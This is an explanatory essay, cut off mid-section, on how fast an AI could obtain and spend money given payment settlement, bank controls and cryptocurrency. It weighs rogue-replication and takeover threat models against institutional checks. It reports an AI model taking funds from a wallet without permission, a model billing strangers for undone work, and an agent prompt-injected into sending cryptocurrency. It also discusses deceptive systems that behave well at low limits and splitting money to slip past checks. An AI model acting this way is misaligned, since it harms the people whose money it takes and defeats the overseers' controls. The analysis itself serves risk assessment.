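# How fast an AI could move and spend money: payment settlement, banking controls and cryptocurrency

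## What happens between deciding to pay and being able to spend

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, such as logging in to a website, ordering goods and paying for them. Some accounts of dangerous AI assume that such an agent, thinking far faster than people, could get money and spend it on equipment, services and hired help before anyone reacted. Whether it could depends on payment systems as well as on the AI. Payment systems are the networks, institutions and rules that move money between accounts, and they have opening hours, limits on payment size and checks on who is paying whom.

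Some software already pays without a person approving each purchase. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that trade and pay, describes x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started. When an agent sends a request to a web server, the server replies with machine-readable payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request. In early 2026 x402 had its first users but was not yet a standard. It suits small purchases, such as a data feed or a little computing time. Larger expenses, such as a rack of servers or a month's wages, more often go through banks, which involves more steps.

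### One transfer of $50,000

Suppose a company in Ohio owes a supplier in Texas $50,000, and the two use different banks. A clerk at the company logs in to its bank's website, enters the amount and the supplier's account number, and presses send. This creates an instruction called a payment order, but no money has moved yet.

The company's bank now has to establish that the instruction came from the company (authentication) and that someone entitled to spend the money has agreed to it (authorization). It also checks that the account holds $50,000 and that the payment fits under any cap on the account. At many companies a second employee must approve a payment of this size, so the order may wait until that person is available. A payment started by an AI agent can face the same wait. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent only advises and people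 take every action. At the second, it makes pre-approved kinds of payment within strict limits, and people decide on the exceptions. At the third, it handles a wide range of transactions on its own, and people review them from time to time. At the highest, people set goals and constraints but don't approve individual payments. Authorization can take a second or a day, depending on which level the account holder has chosen.

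The bank then screens the payment by comparing names with sanctions lists and using software to look for signs of fraud or money laundering. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2025) requires such procedures, along with a program for checking who their own customers are, from banks that use FedNow, the US central bank's service for instant payments (bank transfers that arrive within seconds at any hour). Most payments pass without human review, but any that the software flags have to wait for staff.

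The two banks then clear the payment before the money moves. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the CPMI, a committee of central banks, describes clearing as transmitting, reconciling and in some cases confirming transactions. Next comes settlement, the transfer that discharges what one bank owes the other. If both banks hold accounts at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, the Fed subtracts $50,000 from the balance of the company's bank and adds it to that of the supplier's bank.

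The supplier still can't spend the money until its own bank credits its account. eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), the federal regulation on the service, requires a bank that accepts a FedNow payment to pay the recipient immediately. But a bank with reasonable cause to believe that the recipient is not allowed to receive the money can give notice that it needs more time before accepting the payment. Until it accepts, the supplier can't spend the $50,000, even though the Federal Reserve has already paid it to the supplier's bank in Texas.

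Finality, which is separate from all of these steps, is the point after which nobody can undo a payment without the recipient's consent or a legal order. The CPMI calls it "a legally defined moment", and it may not happen when the recipient's account is credited. For example, a shop can spend the proceeds of a card sale weeks before the cardholder disputes the charge and takes the money back.

### The message and the money

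A payment is different from the message about it. FedNow's operating procedures distinguish "value messages", which are payment orders, from "nonvalue messages", such as a supplier's request to be paid, which change no balance at any Federal Reserve Bank. SWIFT, the network that banks around the world use to send each other payment instructions, is a messaging system. *Wholesale Payment Systems*, a booklet from US bank regulators, describes SWIFT's FIN application as the place where users' messages go in and come out, but describes Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire transfer system, as settling individual payments in central bank money. A SWIFT message can cross the world in seconds, but the money moves only when a bank or central bank changes the balances on its books.

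Those balances are also just records. The CPMI defines a payment as the transfer of a monetary claim on a party acceptable to the payee. Here the supplier receives a claim on its bank, and that bank receives a claim on the Federal Reserve from the payer's bank. A computer can change either record in well under a second, so when settlement takes a day, the cause is usually the schedule the banks have agreed to follow.

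Much of that schedule depends on whether payments settle gross or net. Suppose that in one morning customers of the company's bank send $6 million to customers of the supplier's bank, and $5.7 million goes the other way. Under gross settlement, each payment moves separately for its full value, so $11.7 million passes between the banks. Under net settlement, the banks offset the payments against each other, and the company's bank transfers only the $300,000 difference. Banks then don't have to keep large sums ready, but the supplier's $50,000 has to wait, because nobody knows the net figure until the batch closes. The banks also run the risk that one of them fails before the batch settles.

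Fedwire and FedNow settle gross, one payment at a time, as each arrives. Payments don't wait for a batch, but the sending bank needs the money in its account right then, even at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. PYMNTS's *Real-Time Payments Are Changing the Economics of Corporate Liquidity* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve survey to show that payments can move around the clock but the markets banks rely on cannot. The Federal Reserve settles netted payments through its National Settlement Service, which handles the combined obligations of private clearing arrangements such as check clearinghouses and keeps nearly the same weekday hours as Fedwire.

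### Ways to pay compared

The clerk could choose from several payment routes. One is ACH, the automated clearing house, a US network that moves payments in batches and carries most wages and many bills. The table compares it with the other routes, including crypto transfers. Some of those transfers use stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar.

| Payment type | Typical time until the recipient can spend | Opening hours | Size limit | Finality |
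|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Approval in seconds; money usually reaches the seller in one to three business days | Purchases at any hour, settlement on business days | The card's credit line or the bank's cap | The cardholder can often dispute a charge for months |
| Ordinary ACH | One or two banking days | Settlement on banking days only | Banks set their own | Banks can reverse errors and return unauthorized debits |
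| Same-day ACH | A few hours | Three settlement times each banking day | $1 million, rising to $10 million on September 17, 2027 | As for ordinary ACH |
| Wire transfer (Fedwire) | Minutes to hours | 9 p.m. the evening before to 7 p.m. Eastern, Monday to Friday, except holidays | One cent under $10 billion | Final at settlement |
| Instant payment (FedNow, RTP) | Seconds | Always open | $10 million; banks may set less | Final at settlement; the sender can only request a return |
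| Crypto transfer | Seconds to about an hour, depending on the network | Always open | Usually none on the network; exchanges set their own | The network offers no reversal, though some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens |

Ordinary ACH is the slowest of the bank transfers here, though Nacha, which writes the network's rules, estimates that 80% of all ACH payments settle within one banking day. The rest are credits (payments the sender pushes out), which can take two banking days if the sender chooses. Weekends and federal holidays add to the wait because ACH does not settle when the National Settlement Service is closed. Nacha's *ACH Payments Fact Sheet* reports that the network carried 35.2 billion payments worth $93 trillion in 2025, with same-day payments making up about 4% by both number and value. Same-day payments are growing quickly, and PYMNTS's *Same Day ACH Volume Jumps 37% as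 Businesses Fill the Gap* (2026) reports 470.4 million of them in the third quarter of 2026.

Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedACH Processing Schedule* sets three settlement times for banks' same-day files. A file arriving by 10:30 a.m. Eastern settles at 1 p.m., one arriving by 2:45 p.m. settles at 5 p.m., and one arriving by 4:45 p.m. settles at 6 p.m. Everything else settles at 8:30 a.m. on a later banking day.

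Wires settle individually, so they don't wait for a batch. The Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Action To Expand Fedwire Funds Service and National Settlement Service* (2025) describes Fedwire settlement as "immediate, final, and irrevocable", and announces a sixth operating day, Sunday, for 2028 or 2029. The supplier's $50,000 would be larger than most wires in 2024, when the median was about $18,000 and the average was $5.4 million.

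Instant payments are faster still. Before FedNow opened, Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Asked and answered* (2021) said that most payments would settle in a few seconds and that a time limit, then set at 20 seconds, would prevent any payment from staying in the system longer. The maximum payment size now meets ordinary business needs, having risen from $1 million to $10 million on November 12, 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025). Customers may face a much lower limit. When the network maximum was still $1 million, Federal Reserve Financial Services gave the default limit as $100,000, and banks could also cap the running total sent from an account, with a tighter cap for new account holders.

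A $50,000 payment is below the limits of all the bank networks. A $50 million payment could go in one wire, but it would have to be split into five payments on FedNow or fifty on same-day ACH. Any of these payments would also be subject to whatever the sender's bank allows.

### Five stages and a sum

A transfer is only one piece of the route from having no money to having a delivered machine or a hired worker. The whole route has five stages:

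1. Obtain money, by earning it, trading, borrowing or stealing.
2. Get an account that can hold and send it.
3. Move the money to where it will be useful.
4. Keep it from being stopped, whether by a hold, a freeze or a reversal.
5. Spend it, which requires a seller willing to deliver.

Every stage takes time, and the time is of three kinds:

elapsed time = thinking time + processing time + waiting time

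Thinking time is the time the buyer spends deciding, planning and writing instructions. Processing time is the time computers take to carry out those instructions. Waiting time is the delay caused by other people, opening hours and rules. If a bank employee spends an afternoon reviewing a flagged payment, that afternoon is waiting time, because thinking time includes only the buyer's own thinking.

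Put the Ohio clerk's payment into the sum. The clerk sits down at 6:30 on a Friday morning, spends two hours comparing the invoice with the order, and presses send at 8:30. The bank uses ordinary ACH, which settles at 8:30 a.m. on the next banking day, Monday. If the supplier's bank credits the money at once, the supplier can spend it 74 hours after the clerk sat down. Allow the computers six minutes in all, and the sum in hours is

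74 = 2 + 0.1 + 71.9

Now replace the clerk with a system that thinks a thousand times faster. The two hours become 7.2 seconds, and the total falls from 74 hours to a little over 72. That is a saving of 2.7%. Infinitely fast thought would save 2.7% as well, because no speed-up of the thinking can recover more than the two hours that thinking took. In general, if thinking runs *s* times faster, the share of time saved is

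(thinking time ÷ total time) × (1 − 1/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who in the 1960s applied the same reasoning to programs that run only partly in parallel.

The result depends heavily on the type of payment. If the clerk had used same-day ACH and the bank had submitted its file by 10:30, the money would have settled at 1 p.m. on Friday. The whole process would have taken 6.5 hours without any faster thinking, and the clerk's two hours of thought would have been 31% of it. Over FedNow, even if the payment takes the full 20 seconds, the clerk's thinking accounts for nearly all the delay. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut the total from two hours and 20 seconds to about 27 seconds. Faster thinking saves a larger share of the total time when payments settle quickly, so an estimate that assumes one speed for the whole banking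 system will be wrong for some payments.

Because of deadlines, waiting time can depend on when the thinking ends. Suppose the clerk starts at 3 p.m. on Friday and finishes at 5. The last same-day ACH deadline was 4:45, so the payment settles on Monday morning, 65.5 hours after the start. A system that finishes in seven seconds catches the deadline (if its bank takes orders that late), and the money settles at 6 p.m. on Friday, 62.5 hours earlier. A faster thinker has this advantage only when a deadline falls between the two finishing times, and the most it can save is the wait until the next settlement.

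Apart from such cases, thinking faster saves a system time only where thinking caused the delay. It greatly shortens stages that consist mostly of the system's own decisions, such as choosing what to buy or comparing a hundred suppliers, but does little to shorten a bank's review of a new customer or a seller's wait for a signature. Those waits would shrink if the bank or seller chose to hand its side to a fast machine too.

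The stages can also overlap or be completed in advance. An AI agent could look for suppliers while a payment clears, or have someone open accounts months before it needed them. The total time is therefore the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and it depends on when counting starts. An account that takes three weeks to open adds up to three weeks if counting starts with the first plan, but nothing if it starts on the day the system tries to spend and the account is already open.

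## The case that money would not slow an AI down

Several writers on AI risk expect payments and bank checks to delay a capable AI only slightly. Few discuss payment systems in detail. Their arguments are mostly about how much an AI could earn, how many copies could work at once, and how easily it could buy things without the seller learning that the buyer was an AI.

### Earning money and renting servers

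Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the argument on his blog, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He doesn't assume superintelligence. He supposes an AI that can do roughly whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asks how many copies of it there could be. In his example, training the AI takes 10^30 computing operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for

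10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. Run side by side, that is several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky assumes the AI copies would have the skills of highly paid scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders (who trade using mathematical models). He expects them to spend their earnings on hardware to run more copies, which would then earn more. He says the speed is hard to predict, but finds it "quite possible for them to amass huge amounts of resources quickly".

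Karnofsky deals with payment in two footnotes. In one, AIs rent servers through human allies or by posing as a customer, since a company like Amazon doesn't generally need to see the person renting server time. In the other, an AI signs an agreement digitally and pays by bank wire or cryptocurrency. Much of his argument depends on the allies. A person the AI has persuaded, paid or threatened can sign leases and own property, so the servers would officially belong to a human, and the authorities would find it hard to detect the danger. He thinks even a single AI at large could begin this way, and that its activity might look like a group of people renting servers to run trading strategies.

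Karnofsky sets no deadline for any of this, so bank delays would hardly affect such a plan, provided nobody noticed it in the meantime.

### AI systems outside anyone's control

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, describes a similar loop in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In this scenario, AI systems that nobody controls earn revenue, spend it on computing power and use that power to run more copies. The copies also have to find processors for rent or sale, keep them working and stay ahead of people trying to shut them down. The argument relies on there being many sellers of processors, some of whom ask buyers few questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that copies that make money more efficiently or evade detection better would outcompete the others. This selection could make the population better at earning even if no single copy planned it.

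The models of 2024 could not work alone for long enough to do this. Even GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had only a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* contrasts that with the weeks-long tasks that replication would probably require. The gap has since narrowed, and in late 2026 the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is consistent with METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites in a survey by university and industry researchers (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, 2 hours and 17 minutes grows to an eight-hour day in about 13 months and to a forty-hour week in early 2028, or sooner if progress is speeding up.

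Models faced obstacles besides task length. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested the separate skills that replication requires. Allen and colleagues report that models could set up cloud servers and write self-spreading programs, but could not carry out the whole sequence and struggled in particular with identity verification. Those tests date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

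A more recent incident resembles the first step of the loop, on a tiny scale. On June 26, 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI was updating a crypto trading app and needed to pay fees on a test network. After failing to get free tokens, it used a funded wallet without permission (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). The tokens had little real value, but the model took them from someone else because an ordinary programming job required funds.

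An AI that secretly ran copies of itself on its developer's servers would need no money for computing power, so payment delays could not slow that part of its plan. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It concluded that those agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes METR's warning that the risk could increase rapidly.

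### Paying in cryptocurrency

The argument is that an AI could avoid banks' identity checks by using cryptocurrency. A crypto wallet is software that holds secret keys, and whoever has the keys can spend the money. Xu (2026), who wants AI agents to become economic equals of people, notes in *The Agent Economy* that an agent can generate its own keys and start transacting immediately, without a bank account or government identification. Xu expects agents to carry out thousands of tasks in parallel and settle what they owe one another in real time, in payments as small as $0.0000001.

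Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, see danger in the same features. No bank can halt or reverse a transfer on a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers), and blockchain addresses don't carry real names. Agents can also use smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that pay automatically once their conditions are met. A supplier who wouldn't trust an anonymous buyer can trust the program to pay, and may not find out that the buyer is an AI. Marino and Juels would treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because an agent can use cryptocurrency to get so many other things.

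The agents in the real cases in the paper's 2026 revision were less competent. One, named Lobstar Wilde, meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent $100,000 in cryptocurrency to an attacker who had slipped it a malicious command. Neither agent got anything for the money, but no one stopped either payment.

Marino and Juels concede that authorities can still act at on-ramps and off-ramps, the services that turn bank money into cryptocurrency and back, and that some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens. But they argue that an agent might learn to avoid those controls, and that as more people accept stablecoins, the agent would have less need to turn them into bank money.

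Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, work out what an agent would need to support itself. The agent in their title pays its own way and copies itself across different providers, so that no single company can easily shut it down. To pay its way, it has to satisfy a break-even condition over some period:

expected revenue ≥ running the model + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

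One AI agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, according to its builder's LinkedIn post. Another AI system, MiniMax M2.5, reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. If one agent had both that income and that cost, running it for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for anything the hourly figure doesn't cover.

To survive attempts to remove it, the agent must also start new copies faster than people shut them down. Payment speed matters a great deal because growth compounds. Suppose a group of copies takes three days to earn enough to double its servers. If payment and delivery are instant, the group doubles ten times in 30 days and ends up 1,024 times as large. If payment and the seller's checks add two days to each round, it doubles six times and ends up 64 times as large. These numbers are invented, but with any similar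 ones, a short wait in each round makes a large difference.

In Qu and colleagues' scenario, the agent would buy computing power from services that accept cryptocurrency and hire people for physical work through sites such as RentaHuman. They acknowledge that there is little evidence so far of agents supporting themselves for long periods. They answer the objection that cloud companies and governments would block such agents by arguing that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". That may be right, but an agent could exist for years without having enough money to buy much.

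Allen and colleagues also warn of agents that nobody can switch off, which they call Unstoppable Autonomous Agents. (Juels co-edited their survey, so it does not independently support his earlier paper.) But they reject the idea that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. With a wallet, an agent can pay without asking a person each time, yet its operator can still turn off the servers it runs on. Automated payment does not require a blockchain either, since AI agents already make payments through ordinary financial systems. The argument therefore depends less on cryptocurrency than its supporters suggest. It also covers more cases, because an agent with access to somebody's bank account could pay automatically too.

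### Speed in financial markets

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada study AI that banks and investment funds choose to use. Their 2024 paper, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, uses a game-theoretic model of how these institutions behave under stress. Each can keep its risky investments or sell them. If others are about to sell, it pays to sell first, because the first seller might get 98 cents on the dollar and the last one 70. Expecting a rush to sell is therefore enough to start one. In the model, AI makes this worse because it processes information better and acts faster, and because institutions that rely on the same data tend to reach the same decision at the same time.

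The same two economists write in VoxEU's *AI financial crises* that stress that once took days or weeks to develop could then play out in minutes or hours. They acknowledge that AI might steady markets instead, depending on the shock and the objectives people give it. Danielsson's later column, VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability*, urges financial authorities to connect their own AI systems directly to those of private institutions and to set up emergency lending that starts automatically. Automatic lending would be unnecessary if officials could always meet and decide in time.

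The banks and funds that Danielsson and Uthemann describe already have accounts, credit and permission to trade. Their work therefore supports the claim that money can move very fast between established institutions, but not that a newcomer could quickly become one. An AI that a bank had put in charge of its trading would start with that access.

### The argument in four premises

These writers don't all make the same argument, but the strongest combined version has four premises:

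1. Money can be had online. A capable AI can earn it, win it by trading or steal it, without a body or a legal identity.
2. Transfers are nearly instant, so the AI can spend money almost as soon as it gets it.
3. Many accounts can work in parallel, so a limit on one account does not limit the total.
4. Sellers take money from strangers, and will deliver computing power, equipment or labor without finding out who is really buying.

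If all four are true, an AI can turn a plan into working equipment in little more time than it takes to think and have the goods delivered, and it may finish before people react.

All four claims are empirical, but each needs different evidence. The first depends on the models' skill, so the answer can change with each new release. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven leading models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. They ran up about $2,800 in model costs and $360 in purchases, and one model, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Three days is very little time for a new business, though, and almost every agent chose to be inactive for most of it.

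Payment rules and statistics can show whether the second premise is true, once it is clear whether "transfer" means that the money has arrived or that nobody can take it back. The third is partly a fact about software and partly a guess about institutions. Anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies of a program, but banks and exchanges decide whether those copies get a thousand accounts. Whether the fourth is true probably depends on the size of the order, since a seller risks less on an hour of server time than on a warehouse full of machines.

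The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true of the same money. A wallet that takes a second to create is little use for paying a seller who accepts only bank wires. The money also has to stay available until the AI has spent it. Marino and Juels expect blockchains to ensure this. Karnofsky relies more on secrecy, arguing that the money would seem to belong to an ordinary customer, so nobody would try to freeze it.

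## The case that banks, laws and sellers would set the pace

An AI can speed up its own thinking, but it still has to wait for a bank to open an account, a compliance officer to release a payment, and a supplier to ship. People who expect institutions to set the pace think these waits would hold even a very capable AI to roughly the speed of an ordinary customer.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because people and organizations have to rearrange their work around it. They distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (the ability to modify one's environment). They argue that people would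 lose control only if growing capability turned into power and that power then escaped human direction. They would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful than try to ensure that very powerful systems have acceptable goals, as much safety research does. They count financial controls among the existing layers of protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the point that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that doubled its speed still couldn't send a payment over Fedwire on a Saturday, because the service is closed.

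Slow adoption is a weaker protection because it restrains only an AI that needs organizations to adopt it, and an AI stealing money doesn't need that. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption doesn't restrain human attackers, and the same applies to an AI acting on its own behalf. Against attackers they rely on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and on checks at later steps, such as screening orders for synthetic biology. They admit that governments have invested too little in this. For payments, their case therefore depends on the checks that banks and sellers have in place when an AI tries to move or spend money.

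Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to hand over responsibility gradually. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with something important. Similarly, a company might let an agent spend $100 before letting it spend $100,000. Starting with small sums would catch a careless system, but probably not one that behaves well only while the sums are small. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect it. If those methods fail, a deceptive system's clean record on small payments would earn it a higher limit.

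### Slowing payments on purpose

Some regulators want to restore a little of the delay that instant payments removed. The clearest argument comes from India, where reported digital payment frauds rose from 260,000 in 2021, worth ₹5.5 billion, to 2.8 million in 2025, worth ₹229 billion (roughly $2.5 billion). The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposes a one-hour wait when a person sends more than ₹10,000 (roughly $100) to another account. The bank would provisionally debit the payer's account, and the payer could cancel within the hour. If the payment looked unusual, the bank could explain its suspicion and ask the payer to confirm.

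The delay would apply to payments above ₹10,000, which make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. Another option in the same paper would cap the money an account could receive at ₹2.5 million a year (under $30,000) until its bank had seen proof that the customer genuinely needed more. That cap would hinder an AI trying to build up funds more than the one-hour delay would.

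The Reserve Bank of India also lists objections to the delay. Banks would have to rebuild parts of their systems, and customers used to instant transfers might not understand why some now take an hour. The proposal lets payers exempt people they trust, and a fraudster could talk a victim into using that exemption. It excludes payments to merchants and covers only individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships, so it would not delay a large company buying servers. The proposal was still under study in late May, according to CAalley's *RBI weighs adding 'friction' to digital payments to tackle online fraud* (2026).

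The Indian paper cites similar delays in other countries as precedents. British banks may hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Banks in Singapore must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after certain risky steps, such as setting up digital banking on a new device.

These measures are aimed at human fraudsters, and how well they work can depend heavily on the person doing the checking. Criminals in India now rarely take over accounts. Instead, they persuade the owners to send the money themselves, and the owners pass every authentication step because they are the real account holders. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But judging by the Indian figures, people are already persuasive enough to get a great many payments approved.

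A compulsory wait works differently, because greater intelligence doesn't shorten it. But an AI could use the wait to prepare answers to whatever the bank might ask. If it thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a one-hour wait gives it the equivalent of about six weeks of human thought.

Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), of the International Monetary Fund but writing in their own names, argue in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* that outcomes will depend on institutions as much as on technology. Their main worry, as quoted by Fintech News Singapore, is that adaptive systems will "make irreversible payments without proper controls, checks, or accountability". Davidovic and Tourpe would let AI interpret what a customer wants and choose how to get it, but keep authorization and settlement deterministic, so that the same payment order always gets the same answer. If an agent's limit were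 $50,000, a $60,000 purchase would then fail however well the agent argued for it, because the program enforcing the limit would not consider the argument.

Not all officials put caution first, and some regulators are removing the friction that this case relies on. Christopher Waller, the Federal Reserve governor who oversees its payment services, expects AI to make payments more efficient and secure while creating new risks, according to *Fed's Waller sees transformative potential in AI payments* (Campbell, 2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a June speech that central banks have worked for years to promote responsible AI adoption in finance (*Agents of change*, Breeden, 2026). The Federal Reserve also raised FedNow's payment limit tenfold five months before India's central bank proposed its delay.

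### Noticing in time

Suppose that an AI outside anyone's control has stolen $5 million and wants to buy a room full of servers. The case that institutions would set the pace rests on five claims. To open a bank account, the AI must prove an identity or find a person or company to stand in for it. If it makes an unusual payment, software will flag it and an employee will review it. The sum is large enough that the victim will notice the loss and investigators can look for the money as it moves. Once they find it, a bank or a stablecoin issuer can freeze whatever is left. A company selling $5 million of hardware will also want to know who is buying it and where it is going.

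Two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

In online arguments about AI takeover, skeptics most often claim that people would notice what the AI was doing. Some grant that a superintelligence could steal cryptocurrency, since people do it regularly, but doubt that it could turn the coins into anything dangerous quickly enough and without being noticed. A common reply is that discovery hardly matters once the AI has spread too widely for anyone to stop it. That reply works better for software than for money, because a program copied onto a thousand computers keeps running after people learn of it. A bank may freeze an account as soon as it learns of a theft, and the thief then can't spend whatever is left.

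The five checks also don't all have to work. The opposite case fails if any one of its premises is false, whereas here a single check that holds is enough to stop the purchase. Imagine that each check stops half of all attempts, independently of the others. The chance of passing all five is

0.5^5 ≈ 3%

An AI that tries once with the whole $5 million will probably lose it. But if it makes 100 separate attempts with $50,000 each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

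1 − (1 − 0.5^5)^100 ≈ 96%

On average, about three attempts would get through, carrying a total of $156,000. The single large attempt has the same average, because it has about a 3% chance of keeping $5 million. Splitting the money makes it nearly certain that some will get through, but does not raise the expected total unless small payments get lighter checks. Both sides can therefore be partly right, because an AI could almost always get some money past the checks but still not have enough to buy a room full of servers.

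Real checks aren't independent. A shell company that convinces the bank may well convince the seller too, so five real checks would stop fewer attempts than five independent ones. Attempts are also linked, because a bank that catches one may look for the others.

### Delay falls on strangers

The AI in that example is a newcomer with no history and no contacts. A middle view holds that most of the delay falls on newcomers, and that an AI working inside an established company or government would avoid much of it, because the organization already has accounts, credit, staff and suppliers that passed the checks years ago.

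In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a forum thread from about 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, asked how an AI on an internet-connected computer might gain control of physical resources. One commenter suggested that it could do so legally, by running a very successful business. The commenter imagined that Google's founders had really stumbled on an AI that invented both their search algorithm and their business model. This kind of takeover would be slow, but an AI that feared discovery might prefer it to a risky attempt to seize power quickly.

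Another commenter doubted that an AI in charge of a company would really control it, because a chief executive can negotiate a merger but can't hire scientists and tell them to mass-produce nerve gas. Someone replied that a company like Google could buy up robot manufacturers or fund bioengineering without giving reasons, and that outsiders would invent plausible ones. The commenter's objection is strong for orders that would shock the staff, but much weaker for servers, warehouse space and contractors, which companies pay for every week.

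The same $5 million order looks routine when it comes from a firm that has bought servers from one supplier for ten years. The supplier knows the address and ships on 30-day credit, so the machines can arrive before the firm pays. When the payment goes out, it resembles last quarter's. If an AI placed the order within the authority the firm gave it, nobody outside the firm has a reason to stop it.

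*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a story of this kind. Its most advanced systems work for a leading AI company with close ties to the US government, so they don't have to start from an anonymous wallet. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that attempts to find a middle ground between that scenario and their own view can be inconsistent, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology changes society. On the narrower matter of money, the two views are compatible, because most banks are slow with strangers and quick with long-standing customers.

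In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor generally expect a company that is careless with AI to lose business or face regulators. They make an exception for very large organizations, whose failure could do catastrophic damage before that happened, and they see this as a reason to spread power more widely.

Companies are also starting to give AI agents control of their cash, and these agents don't need to open accounts. PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026) reports that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has warned of herd behavior among such agents. Danielsson and Uthemann give a similar warning about trading systems.

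Slow adoption of AI agents would not necessarily prevent fast losses. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. Companies might take ten years to give agents control of their payments, raising the limits a little each year. If the agents then began to act against their owners, the money would still leave as fast as the payment system allowed.

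Inside an organization, the checks that matter most are its own spending limits, second approvers and auditors. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system access only to what its task requires, and adding circuit breakers, which halt operations automatically when some measure crosses a safety threshold. Stock markets added new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices suddenly plunged. A company can install such controls without waiting for its bank, but it can also switch them off to save time.

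### Five questions with measurable answers

The disagreement depends on five questions. Each needs separate answers for newcomers and established organizations because, under the middle view, newcomers would be slow and established organizations would be fast.

| Question | What to measure | Expected if money is no obstacle | Expected if institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon can an AI spend what it gains? | Time from a sale, trade or theft to money that can pay a bill | Seconds to hours | Days to weeks |
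| Who gets an account? | Share of applicants accepted, and time to approval | Almost anyone, directly or through a helper | Only people and organizations that prove who they are |
| How fast does money move? | Time from payment order to spendable balance, by size and country | Seconds | Hours or days for large or unusual payments |
| How much do banks and authorities stop or recover? | Share of suspicious or stolen money held, frozen or returned | Too little to change the outcome | Most of any large sum |
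| How soon does the money buy anything large? | Time from first contact with a seller to delivery, by order size | Little more than shipping time | Weeks or months of vetting and contracts |

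## How soon earnings and market gains become spendable cash

A brokerage account can show a $100,000 profit days before its owner can spend it. Until the owner sells the shares, the profit depends on someone buying them at the displayed price. After the sale, the broker owes the owner the money, but the buyer's side has not yet paid the broker. An AI that trades would have to wait for both the sale and the payment. An AI that sells goods or services would often wait longer, because card processors and online marketplaces hold new sellers' money.

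### From a sale to a bank balance

If an AI agent sells $100,000 of US shares from a brokerage account it manages, an exchange matches the order with a buyer in a fraction of a second. That fixes the price, but the shares and cash don't move until settlement. *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*, a guide from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes settlement as the official transfer of securities to the buyer's account and cash to the seller's.

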